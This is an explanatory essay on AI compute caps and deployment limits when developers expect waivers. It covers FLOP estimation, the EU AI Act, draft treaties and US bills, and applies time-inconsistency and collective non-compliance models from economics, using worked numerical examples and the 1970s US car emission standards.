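# Compute caps and deployment limits on AI when waivers are expected

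## What the limits are and what counts as a waiver

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train AI models, or on the share of its computing power it may devote to a given activity. A deployment limit is a rule that forbids, delays or restricts the release of a model or its use by outside customers or the company's own staff. Researchers, legislators and some company heads have proposed both as ways to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, or to halt it until safety work catches up.

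With such rules, as with limits in other fields, companies plan around what they expect the authorities to do, which may differ from what the law requires. A company that expects relief may build as if the limit did not exist. If enough companies do so, enforcement may become so damaging that the authorities grant the relief after all. As of December 2026, no country appears to have a ceiling on training compute in force, and no treaty sets one. Most of the evidence on this mechanism therefore comes from limits on other things, such as car emissions and public debt, and applies to AI only by analogy.

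### Counting training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer performs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Hence the usual estimate:

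training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. One of the European Commission's worked examples, which appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some fifty times as much.

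The same quantity can also be calculated from the chips' running time and speed. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common type of chip made by Nvidia. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, which over that time would come to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's figure is 6.5 × 10²³, so the chips must have run at about half their peak speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests comparing the results of the two methods as one way to check what a developer declares.

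Neither method is exact. The European Commission (2025) accepts an error of 30% either way in its guidelines for model providers. It counts the computing power that a developer spends on generating private training data, even if the developer later discards the data. It does not count failed experiments or the training of a large "parent" model whose abilities the developer then distils into a smaller one. Changing what counts can loosen or tighten a rule even if its numerical limit stays the same.

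Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capabilities than compute, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate the compute in advance. Compute also rises with cost, as Erben and colleagues note, so a high threshold affects the richest companies and not small ones. It is also physically traceable, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can locate and count.

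Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability, though. Developers now also gain capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers and by training on data from other models, and a count of training operations captures these gains poorly. Methods are improving too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A fixed ceiling therefore becomes looser over time, and a regulator who wants to hold capability steady has to keep lowering it. This gives everyone a good reason to expect the limit to change.

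### Duties, ceilings, shares and waits

The best-known compute threshold in force, in the European Union's AI Act, places duties on providers but does not limit how large a model they may train. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

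Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap training itself. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data beforehand and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. The Commission's small example model would need approval, and DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal to train.

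To support the ceiling, the draft bars anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An illegal run on them would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four at a realistic half speed, so it would be possible in principle but too slow to be practical.

Other proposals set different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. Among the plans reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), one would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵, while another would reserve everything above 10²⁴ for a multinational consortium. The highest of these thresholds is 250 times the lowest, partly because it bans training, while the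 other two restrict who may do it.

A company could respect a ceiling on the size of each run and still advance quickly by doing many smaller runs. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose regulating how a company divides its computing power instead. Their group, the AI Futures Project, suggests as an example that at least 70% should go to running finished models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. If both are shares of a company's whole computing power, 5% is left for unpublished research and training. To spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research, the company would publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, which would discourage it from hiding capabilities work there. The government would adjust the shares as it measured what new models can do. Setting the customers' share at 100% would amount to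 a pause. Lifland and colleagues call these proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them.

The remaining kind of rule limits when a company may release a finished model or use it internally. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that under his proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a more capable successor. A competent agency could extend the wait considerably, according to a passage quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar rule with a delay of perhaps nine months.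 Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, thinks Amodei's version would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

### Law, bills and promises in December 2026

The AI Act is the only law among the rules described so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model recalled from the market. A breach of duties could therefore lead to a limit on deployment. The Act also bans some uses outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child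 abuse material, takes effect this month.

In the United States the comparable texts are bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two from July. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the means to shut their systems down. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently, pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and require federal approval before deployment, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described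 it as unlikely to pass Congress. Bills lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before a new one convenes in January.

Amodei's waiting period is not yet a bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his five principles an early outline of possible legislation and describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary. One of those steps is to delay the start of training for the company's next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its chief executive's proposals. He objects that the one federal bill the company has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams.

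President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord describes four layers of control, detailed in Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. The Accord does not specify a common auditor or a standard testing method.

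The Accord also compels nothing. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no commitment. The signatories use "will" only where they promise to meet regularly and work out standards. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

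### Forms of waiver

From here on, "waiver" broadly means any relief from a limit. Relief takes several forms, most of which appear in the texts above.

The clearest kind of waiver is a written exemption. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. The AI Act has a milder counterpart, which lets a provider above 10²⁵ FLOP contest the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). With a licence, the authority decides case by case, as the treaty's inspectors would for medium-sized training runs and a federal department would for deployment under the Sanders–Casar bill.

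A postponement delays a rule without changing it. Providers whose models were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Union has since postponed other parts of the Act. An amendment changes the rule itself, and it is a waiver only if it loosens the limit. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

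Non-enforcement is harder to see because the legal text doesn't change. For the first year after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission had no power to enforce them. The Commission said in its guidelines that the duties still applied, but it also promised "particular consideration" to companies that were about to place their first systemic-risk model on the market and expected trouble complying. Companies had to judge for themselves how seriously to take the statement that the duties applied.

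The last kind of waiver is given afterwards, when an authority accepts what a company has already done. The Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Under the draft treaty, a government that discovers a run above the ceiling must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. This makes allowance for honest mistakes, which some overruns will be, but it also means that a developer who has broken the ceiling may still get to finish the model.

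### When a limit binds

From here on, a "binding" limit is one that makes actors behave differently than they would without it. This sense is more useful for discussing waivers than the legal one, in which a rule is binding when it creates a legal obligation.

The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP binds a company that wanted to use 4 × 10²⁴ and trains a smaller model instead. It does not bind a start-up that plans a run of 7.5 × 10²², far below the ceiling. Nor does it bind a company that goes ahead with the 4 × 10²⁴ run because it counts on a carve-out, even though the treaty is still in force. A limit can also bind without legal force, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does if the company would otherwise have deployed a new model on the first day.

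This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the limit. Outsiders can see that Anthropic moved a training run from November to January, but not what schedule it would have kept if no one had asked it to slow down. Evidence that a limit binds therefore has to come from comparisons, or from investments that make sense only if the company expects the limit to hold.

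Developers have to invest before they know whether a limit will be enforced. Suppose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is due to take effect in two years. A frontier developer has to order chips and secure electricity well before then. It can prepare for training runs a hundred times larger than the ceiling allows, or it can design its data centres to serve customers with the models it will be permitted to have. If the authorities enforce the ceiling, the developer loses much of what it spent on the first plan. If they waive it, the second plan leaves the developer behind any rival that prepared for larger runs.

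## Why a threat to enforce may not be believed

A developer's choice of plan depends on whether it believes the authorities will enforce the ceiling. They may intend to when they announce it, but they may no longer want to two years later, when the data centres have been built and enforcement would leave some of them idle. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later.

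### Houses on the flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, though, the best response is to protect them with costly dams and levees. If the government announced that it would build no defences, and people believed it, they would live elsewhere and the government would never have to carry out its threat. But people can work out that the government will prefer to protect them once they and their neighbours have built. Unless a law forbids building on the plain, they build there, and the army's engineers then put up the dams.

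The government in this story is sensible and honest. Kydland and Prescott would take discretion away from policymakers because discretion means doing what is best in the current situation, and people anticipate that, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil." The problem doesn't require a conflict of interest either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

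The formal argument compares two ways of choosing a later policy. A government that chooses when the time comes considers only what the policy will do from then on. A government that could bind itself in advance would also count a second effect, which is roughly:

(how much people's earlier decisions respond to the policy they expect) × (how much those earlier decisions matter to society)

By the time the government acts, the earlier decisions have already been made, so it ignores this term. Kydland and Prescott call the resulting policy "consistent" because it is the one the government will actually follow, even though it often differs from the one it announced. The two policies coincide only if one of the two factors is zero, and on the flood plain neither is. With a compute cap, the first factor is large if developers order chips years ahead based on what they expect the authorities to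 do.

Governments can resist the temptation to go back on a policy. Society would gain from letting everyone copy a product once it has been invented, but hardly anyone thinks it reasonable to cancel existing patents, because people understand that this would discourage future research. The damage from giving in is harder to see when a government protects a coast from flooding. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao 2023) models a city whose government has proposed a sea wall against worsening floods. Developers and residents in the model take flood risk into account, but many stay near the sea even over the long run because they expect the government to protect them. Incentives to move inland reduce the problem.

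Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everybody notices when a policymaker departs from them. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* states such a rule for floods as "no flood relief, period." Kydland and Prescott also suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would make it nearly impossible to adjust policy to current conditions. A two-year delay on waivers from a compute cap would make relief much less useful to a company with idle chips, but delaying the cap itself would give developers two years to build.

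*Commitment as irreversible investment* points out that an authority that binds itself also loses option value, the benefit of keeping its choices open until it knows more. That value may be considerable for AI, where a limit can soon become outdated.

### How likely a waiver has to be

A company does not have to be sure of a waiver to act on the prospect. Suppose it is deciding whether to prepare for training runs above a ceiling. Compared with complying, this earns it G if the authorities waive the limit and costs it L if they enforce it. If the company puts the probability of a waiver at q, its expected gain is

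q × G − (1 − q) × L

which is positive when

q > L / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or one in six. A company in this position will prepare to exceed the ceiling even if it thinks the ceiling has a four-in-five chance of holding.

G includes the lead over rivals that complied. L includes any fine and any losses on equipment the company cannot use as planned. If the company can use the extra chips to serve customers, L may be small. If the chips have no other use and L rises to 10, exceeding the limit is worthwhile only if the company has at least an even chance of relief.

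Real companies are unlikely to switch between complying and violating exactly at the threshold. In experiments on compliance with inspections, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) varied the cost of complying and the reward for firms that inspectors found compliant. The violation rate rose with the cost of complying, as theory predicts, but it did not jump from zero to one at the critical values. People seemed to choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. The formula is therefore better at predicting which way behaviour will move than the point at which a given company will stop complying.

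It also treats q as a fixed number, when in fact the authorities will decide on relief after seeing what companies have done.

### Kleit's model

Kleit (1988), then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, takes into account the government's decision whether to enforce in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, with car standards in mind. Congress sets a standard several years ahead, and carmakers can meet it cheaply by redesigning their cars early or expensively by restricting what they sell at the last minute. Carmakers did install pollution controls in the 1970s, after some delay. Simple reasoning suggests that they would not have, because the government would never enforce such a standard against companies that had not prepared. Kleit argues that they prepared because a company cannot be sure who in the government will make the final decision.

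Each round of the model has three stages, after a legislature has written a standard S into law:

1. The firm makes an early improvement F, at a cost of aF².
2. The government sets the standard that will actually apply, either S or something lower.
3. The firm makes up the remaining difference H, at a cost of bH². Usually b is larger than a, because late changes cost more.

At the second stage, a regulatory bureau always wants to enforce the standard S, because its budget depends on a legislative committee whose members tend to be those who wanted the standard. The executive, such as a president, cares about the welfare of the whole country and may prefer to relent. With probability p the executive is "strong", which in this paper means able to overrule the bureau and grant relief. If the executive is "weak", the bureau enforces the standard.

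Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and each unit of improvement is worth 4 to society. The best plan is an early improvement of 2 and a late one of 1, for a standard of 3. This costs the firm 4 + 2 = 6 and gives society benefits of 12, a net gain of 6. If the firm does nothing early, enforcing the standard would cost 2 × 3² = 18 for the same benefits of 12, a net loss of 6. A strong executive would do better to lower the standard to 1, for a net gain of 2. The firm then pays 2 instead of 6, so it saves 4 by not preparing.

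A firm that was certain of relief would therefore invest nothing early. A firm that is unsure weighs the saving against the risk of an expensive scramble. In the last round, the share of the optimal early investment that it makes is

k(p) = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − p))

With a = 1 and b = 2, the firm makes 90% of the optimal early investment when the chance of a strong executive is 25%. This share falls to 75% when the chance is 50%, to 50% when it is 75%, and to 25% when it is 90%. The firm hedges by investing some early because costs rise with the square of the adjustment, which makes a large late adjustment very expensive.

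The model has two rounds. If the executive grants relief in the first, the firm learns that the executive is strong and makes no early investment in the second. The executive weighs this future loss against the immediate gain from relief, which in Kleit's equations is b times the square of the shortfall in early investment. Halving the shortfall therefore cuts the gain to a quarter. When the shortfall is small, even a strong executive will let the bureau enforce.

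The firm can work this out too. It gains nothing by missing the standard slightly, because it will not get relief. It therefore either makes the full early investment or falls far enough short that a strong executive is certain to relent. If a = b = 1 and the government values the next round at 96% of this one, the firm must cut early investment to about 2% of the optimum to be certain of relief. If the government values the next round at only 19% of this one, cutting to about 56% is enough. An executive facing an election may well discount the future that heavily.

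Kleit calculated the highest p at which the firm still makes the full early investment in the first round. With a fixed at 1, some of his results are:

| Weight the government gives the next round | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.960 | 0.545 | 0.466 | 0.426 |
| 0.576 | 0.411 | 0.351 | 0.321 |
| 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.151 |

In the best case, the standard fails once the probability that the executive can grant relief exceeds about 55%. With a short-sighted government, the threshold is 20%. Expensive late adjustment makes enforcement more painful for the government as well as for unprepared firms. In these results, the government's added reluctance to enforce outweighs the added pressure on firms until b reaches about 6, after which the figures hardly change.

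The pattern is more useful than the exact percentages, which depend on convenient assumptions such as squared costs and are not estimates for a real law. Kleit concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" for firms to believe it, and to leave more of the decision to a bureau that ignores the cost of enforcing. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* also predicts that enforcement agencies will care more about the benefits of compliance than about its costs, but treats this as a distortion that legislatures should limit, partly through the agency's budget. The bias that makes an agency's threat believable will also lead it to enforce rules that have turned out to be mistaken. In *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation*, the published version of the model, Kleit (1992) proposes using administrative procedures to commit an agency to its task.

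### From car standards to compute caps

Kleit's model applies most easily to deployment limits that require preparation. A law might forbid the release of an AI model until its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities and secured it against theft. The developer can build up its testing and security over several years (early investment, in Kleit's terms) or leave most of the work until the AI model is finished (late adjustment). If it has left the work undone, enforcement keeps a valuable product from customers for months, and the authorities will come under pressure to grant relief by allowing the release.

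A company complies with a cap on training compute by not building. A developer that ignores the cap therefore spends heavily early, on chips and power it is not supposed to need, whereas Kleit's carmaker saves money early by ignoring the standard. In this respect the cap is closer to the flood plain, where the problem is the houses people have already built.

A carmaker that is behind on meeting a standard has to do something difficult at the last minute, while an AI developer only has to refrain from starting a training run. The developer can't recover the money it has already spent, whether or not the cap is enforced. Enforcement adds the loss of whatever the larger models would have done, along with any damage to lenders, suppliers and workers who depended on them. That damage may be modest if the data centres can run permitted models for customers instead.

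Reusable equipment therefore has two opposite effects. It lowers L, so a company will gamble on a smaller chance of a waiver, but it also lowers the cost of enforcement, so the authorities have less reason to grant one. Equipment useful only for very large training runs reverses both effects. Kleit's results for b show the same opposing effects, but his finding that the government's costs matter more comes from his cost functions, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for data centres.

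One response is to limit how much computing capacity companies build, as well as how much they use for training. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* examines the parallel problem in finance, where governments are tempted to rescue firms in distress. In its model, limiting how much firms may borrow relative to their value removes that temptation. The rule against large unmonitored clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly serves this purpose for compute, but it restricts where chips may be, not how many a monitored company may own.

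The harm that a cap is meant to prevent may also be irreversible. In Kleit's model, each unit of improvement is worth the same amount, so a standard missed by a little does a little harm, and a firm that falls short in the first round can still do better in the second. But authorities cannot withdraw a model trained above a compute cap once others have copied it. Authorities who believe that a single such run could be catastrophic have a much stronger reason to enforce than Kleit's executive does, and developers should find their threat easier to believe. Authorities who doubt the danger, however, will weigh the visible and immediate losses from enforcement against a harm that may never happen. Their wish to protect their reputation for the next round is of little help if the first exception causes the irreversible harm.

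Kleit also assumes that everybody knows the firm's costs. With AI, the state would have to rely heavily on developers to learn what a halt would cost them, how far they could reuse their chips and what the larger model was likely to do. *Fragile Commitments (1992)*, on the regulation of public utilities, notes that in many game-theoretic models, outcomes are inefficient when a regulator knows less than the firm about costs and cannot commit itself. *Rules versus Standards* explains that if a regulator will try to learn a firm's compliance costs before settling the final rule, a firm that is large in its market has an incentive to do too little now to get a softer rule later. Frontier developers are few and large, so they have this incentive. When one of them says it cannot adapt in time, the state may be unable to tell whether the developer could not prepare or chose not to.

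Finally, Kleit's model has only one firm, and that firm cannot change p. But developers can lobby, and several of them can exceed a limit together.

### Writing a stricter limit to allow for leniency

If lawmakers expect to be lenient, they might set a stricter limit than they want. A government willing to accept training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP could set the legal cap at 10²³ and let companies exceed it. *Insincere Rules* (Gilbert, 2015) shows that this approach can work in general. Gilbert calls a rule insincere if it demands something other than the behaviour the rule-maker prefers. An example is a speed limit of 45 miles per hour set by a legislature that wants people to drive at 55.

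Gilbert describes two mechanisms. The first works through punishment. A factory wants to pollute as much as possible, and the government can fine it m dollars for each unit above a cap. Enforcement costs the government e dollars, and it will act only if the fine covers that cost. The factory therefore pollutes up to the point where enforcement is just not worthwhile:

emissions = cap + e / m

If the government wants emissions of 50, enforcement costs $10 and the fine is $1 for each unit over the cap, a cap of 50 leads to emissions of 60. A cap of 40 leads to the 50 the government wanted. This works even if the factory knows why the cap was set lower, because the lower cap raises the fine for any level of emissions above it. A very large fine per unit would also work, but courts and voters may not accept one. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* likewise finds that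 when penalties are fixed, adjusting the standard can substitute for adjusting the fine.

The second mechanism relies on deception and can backfire. Suppose enforcement now brings no fine but forces the factory down to the written cap. The government wants emissions of 60, and it dislikes the cost of enforcing as much as it dislikes being 5 units away from its target. With an honest cap of 60, the factory can emit 65 before the government acts. If the government writes 55 and the factory believes that is the real target, the factory emits 60, the amount the government wants. If the factory knows the target is still 60, it also knows that enforcement would push emissions 5 units below the target and cost the equivalent of another 5. The government will therefore tolerate an excess of 10, so the factory emits 70, which is 5 more than under the honest cap.

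An order to stop a training run resembles this second kind of enforcement. If the state is content with runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, it will not want to halt one of 5 × 10²³ just because the legal limit is 10²³. It would have difficulty hiding that preference, because legislatures debate thresholds in public and usually consult the developers' own experts.

Kleit's model allows a more direct test. In its last round, the firm's early investment is proportional to the written standard. A legislature that expects relief with probability p can therefore restore the full early investment by dividing the standard by k(p). In the numerical example above, where the right standard is 3 and full early investment is 2, this gives:

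| Chance that the executive can grant relief | Written standard needed | Society's net gain if the bureau enforces it | Society's net gain if the executive grants relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | – |
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 | −12 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 12 | −156 | 6 |

The stricter text does produce the early investment, but if the executive turns out to be weak, the bureau holds the firm to a standard that nobody really wanted. On average, society gains less than under the original standard, even though the original produced less investment. The average net gain is 5 compared with 5.5 at p = 0.50, and 1.5 compared with 4.5 at p = 0.75.

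A stricter written standard also strengthens the case for relief. Under the original standard, a firm that has made the full early investment gives the executive no reason to intervene. Under a written standard of 6, the same firm can truthfully argue that enforcement would leave society 18 worse off than a waiver. Kleit holds p constant, but an undecided executive would surely be more willing to intervene with that much at stake. Developers would then expect more relief, the legislature would need an even stricter text, and so on. Immordino and Pagano add in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* that stricter laws need more expensive enforcement in any case.

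Gilbert also sees limits to insincere rules, because some people obey the letter of the law out of duty and end up doing something the rule-maker does not want. A conscientious developer would stay at 10²³ FLOP while less scrupulous rivals trained models ten times as large. Gilbert also suggests that strict rules can help with reluctant enforcers, because an official who hesitates to punish someone for driving one mile per hour over the limit may not hesitate at twenty over. That helps if officials object to harsh penalties for small offences, but does little if they worry about the economic damage from shutting down a training run.

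Whether an agency that can't afford full enforcement should set a stricter or laxer standard depends on the form of the penalty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had advised such agencies to choose a laxer one, but *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) shows that their advice depends on assuming a lump-sum penalty. If the fine is the same however large the violation, tightening the standard makes compliance more expensive without raising the fine. Jones found that then-recent American environmental laws often had penalties that varied, and concluded that agencies short of resources should make their standards stricter. Lowering a compute cap would likewise give developers some added reason to use less compute if they were charged for every FLOP above the cap, but not if the fine were flat.

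Lawmakers who want a limit much tighter than current practice may do better to tighten it gradually. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, find in a theoretical model that laws in strong conflict with prevailing norms may backfire, while gradual tightening can be more effective because it changes the norms. A compute cap needs regular lowering anyway, so it could start near the size of run that developers already consider normal, where few of them would need a waiver.

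## How developers can make enforcement too costly

An authority that would readily enforce a limit against one developer may hesitate to enforce it against most of an industry. Kleit's single carmaker could only guess how likely relief was, but several developers make relief more likely by preparing to exceed a limit together, because each one adds to the cost of enforcement.

### Five developers and one cap

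Suppose five developers face a compute cap. Keeping everyone under it is worth 10 to the regulator, and each developer that has prepared to exceed it adds 4 to the cost of enforcement. The regulator enforces the cap only if the benefit is greater than the cost.

| Developers over the cap | Cost of enforcing | Regulator's net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | enforce |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | enforce |
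| 3 | 12 | −2 | waive |
| 4 | 16 | −6 | waive |
| 5 | 20 | −10 | waive |

As before, a developer that exceeds the cap gains G if the regulator waives it and loses L if the regulator enforces it. If all five comply, a company that exceeded the cap alone would face enforcement and lose L. If all five exceed the cap, a company that went back to complying would give up G, and the regulator would still grant the waiver because four others would be over the cap. Both situations are stable, since no company can do better by changing course alone. The situations in between are unstable because with two developers over the cap, both would rather comply, and with three or four over it, the rest would rather exceed it too.

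Which situation comes about depends on what the developers expect of each other. With G = 10 and L = 2, a company will exceed the cap if it puts the chance of a waiver above one in six. It needs at least two of its four rivals to exceed the cap as well. If it thinks each of them will do so with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of a waiver is

1 − (1 − r)⁴ − 4r(1 − r)³

The probability that the cap is not enforced passes one in six when r, the chance that each rival exceeds the cap, is about 0.19. A company that thinks each rival has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the cap will therefore exceed it too, even though it thinks enforcement is 82% likely. If L rises to 10, r has to reach about 0.39 before the company will exceed the cap.

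The example assumes that enforcement is worth 10 however many developers exceed the cap. If each oversized training run caused separate damage of 10, stopping five of them would be worth 50 and cost 20, so exceeding the cap together would not protect developers from enforcement. A fixed value makes more sense if the danger is that anyone trains a certain kind of model, because stopping two companies out of five then achieves little. But a regulator who takes that danger seriously will value enforcement at far more than 10, and at any value above 20 it would enforce the cap against all five. Shared non-compliance therefore works best against regulators who consider the danger moderate or doubtful.

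### Models of shared non-compliance

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where companies have to invest in advance to make compliance affordable. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, assume that this investment is irreversible. A firm can then force the regulator to drop a planned rule by refusing to invest. They show that an emissions tax alone may not prevent this, but that tradeable permits can. A firm that has cut its emissions can sell its spare permits to one that has not, which gives it a reason to want the limit kept.

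Permits would work better for a cap on the industry's total computing power than for a ceiling on each training run. Under a ceiling, a developer that bought extra allowance could do the kind of run the ceiling is meant to prevent.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, considers standards that require technology nobody has developed yet. According to Puller's (2006) summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Yao assumes that the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not fully know how much the industry could achieve. He proves that the industry then has an incentive to invest too little. But in his model the industry chooses its investment as if it were one company, so the model does not explain how competitors come to underinvest together.

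They may not need an agreement, as Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show for banks. A bank in their model can invest more if it takes on more short-term debt, but it then lacks the cash to keep its projects going in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates. Since a rate cut applies to the whole economy, it also finances worthless projects elsewhere, and this damage does not depend on how many banks need help. The central bank decides when the crisis comes, whatever it promised earlier. If no bank has kept a reserve, it will rescue them when

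w × (total bank investment) ≥ D

Here w is the benefit of rescuing one unit of investment, minus what savers lose in the rescue, and D is the fixed damage from the rate cut.

Suppose, for example, that the banks have 100 of their own capital and that the chance of a crisis is one half. Each unit invested yields 0.2 in safe cash, and in a crisis a bank can promise lenders 0.5 for each unit it refinances. In the model, banks that keep enough cash for a crisis can invest 125, while banks that count on a rescue can invest 182. If w is 0.2 and D is 20, rescuing all the banks is worth 36, which is more than D, so the central bank will do it. If only half the banks had counted on a rescue, saving them would be worth at most 18, which is less than D, and the central bank would let them fail.

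Farhi and Tirole prove that, when the condition holds, there are two equilibria, one in which all the banks prepare for a crisis and one in which they all rely on a rescue. The banks do best in the second, although the first is best for society. Banks that can choose their risks choose ones that will hit them all at the same time, because a bank that fails alone gets no rescue. Breaking up the banks does not help, since their total exposure stays the same. A cap on short-term debt, set before any crisis, makes preparing the only equilibrium.

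The five developers are in much the same position as the banks. Granting a waiver brings the regulator a fixed loss of 10 but avoids a loss of 4 for each company over the cap, so the regulator does better by granting it once at least three companies are over. But while a rate cut helps every bank, a regulator can grant a licence to one developer and refuse it to another. If the regulator is willing to do this, it could be risky for a developer to exceed the cap because others do.

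### Car emissions, 1970–1980

US carmakers went through such a contest in the 1970s. In December 1970 Congress required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the rules for 1970 models allowed. Congress knew that existing technology could not achieve this and wanted to force the industry to develop something better. The Justice Department had already sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls.

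Congress also let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if the companies had tried in good faith, effective technology was not available, and the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for suspensions in the spring of 1972.

William Ruckelshaus, who then ran the agency, refused in May. He had little direct evidence that the companies could comply. Only one of some 500 test cars had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to meet them. His staff adjusted the test results and used them to predict that the companies could probably succeed in time. The National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might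 meet the limits under certain conditions. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a consent decree worsened the lack of information by forbidding the companies to share research on emission controls.

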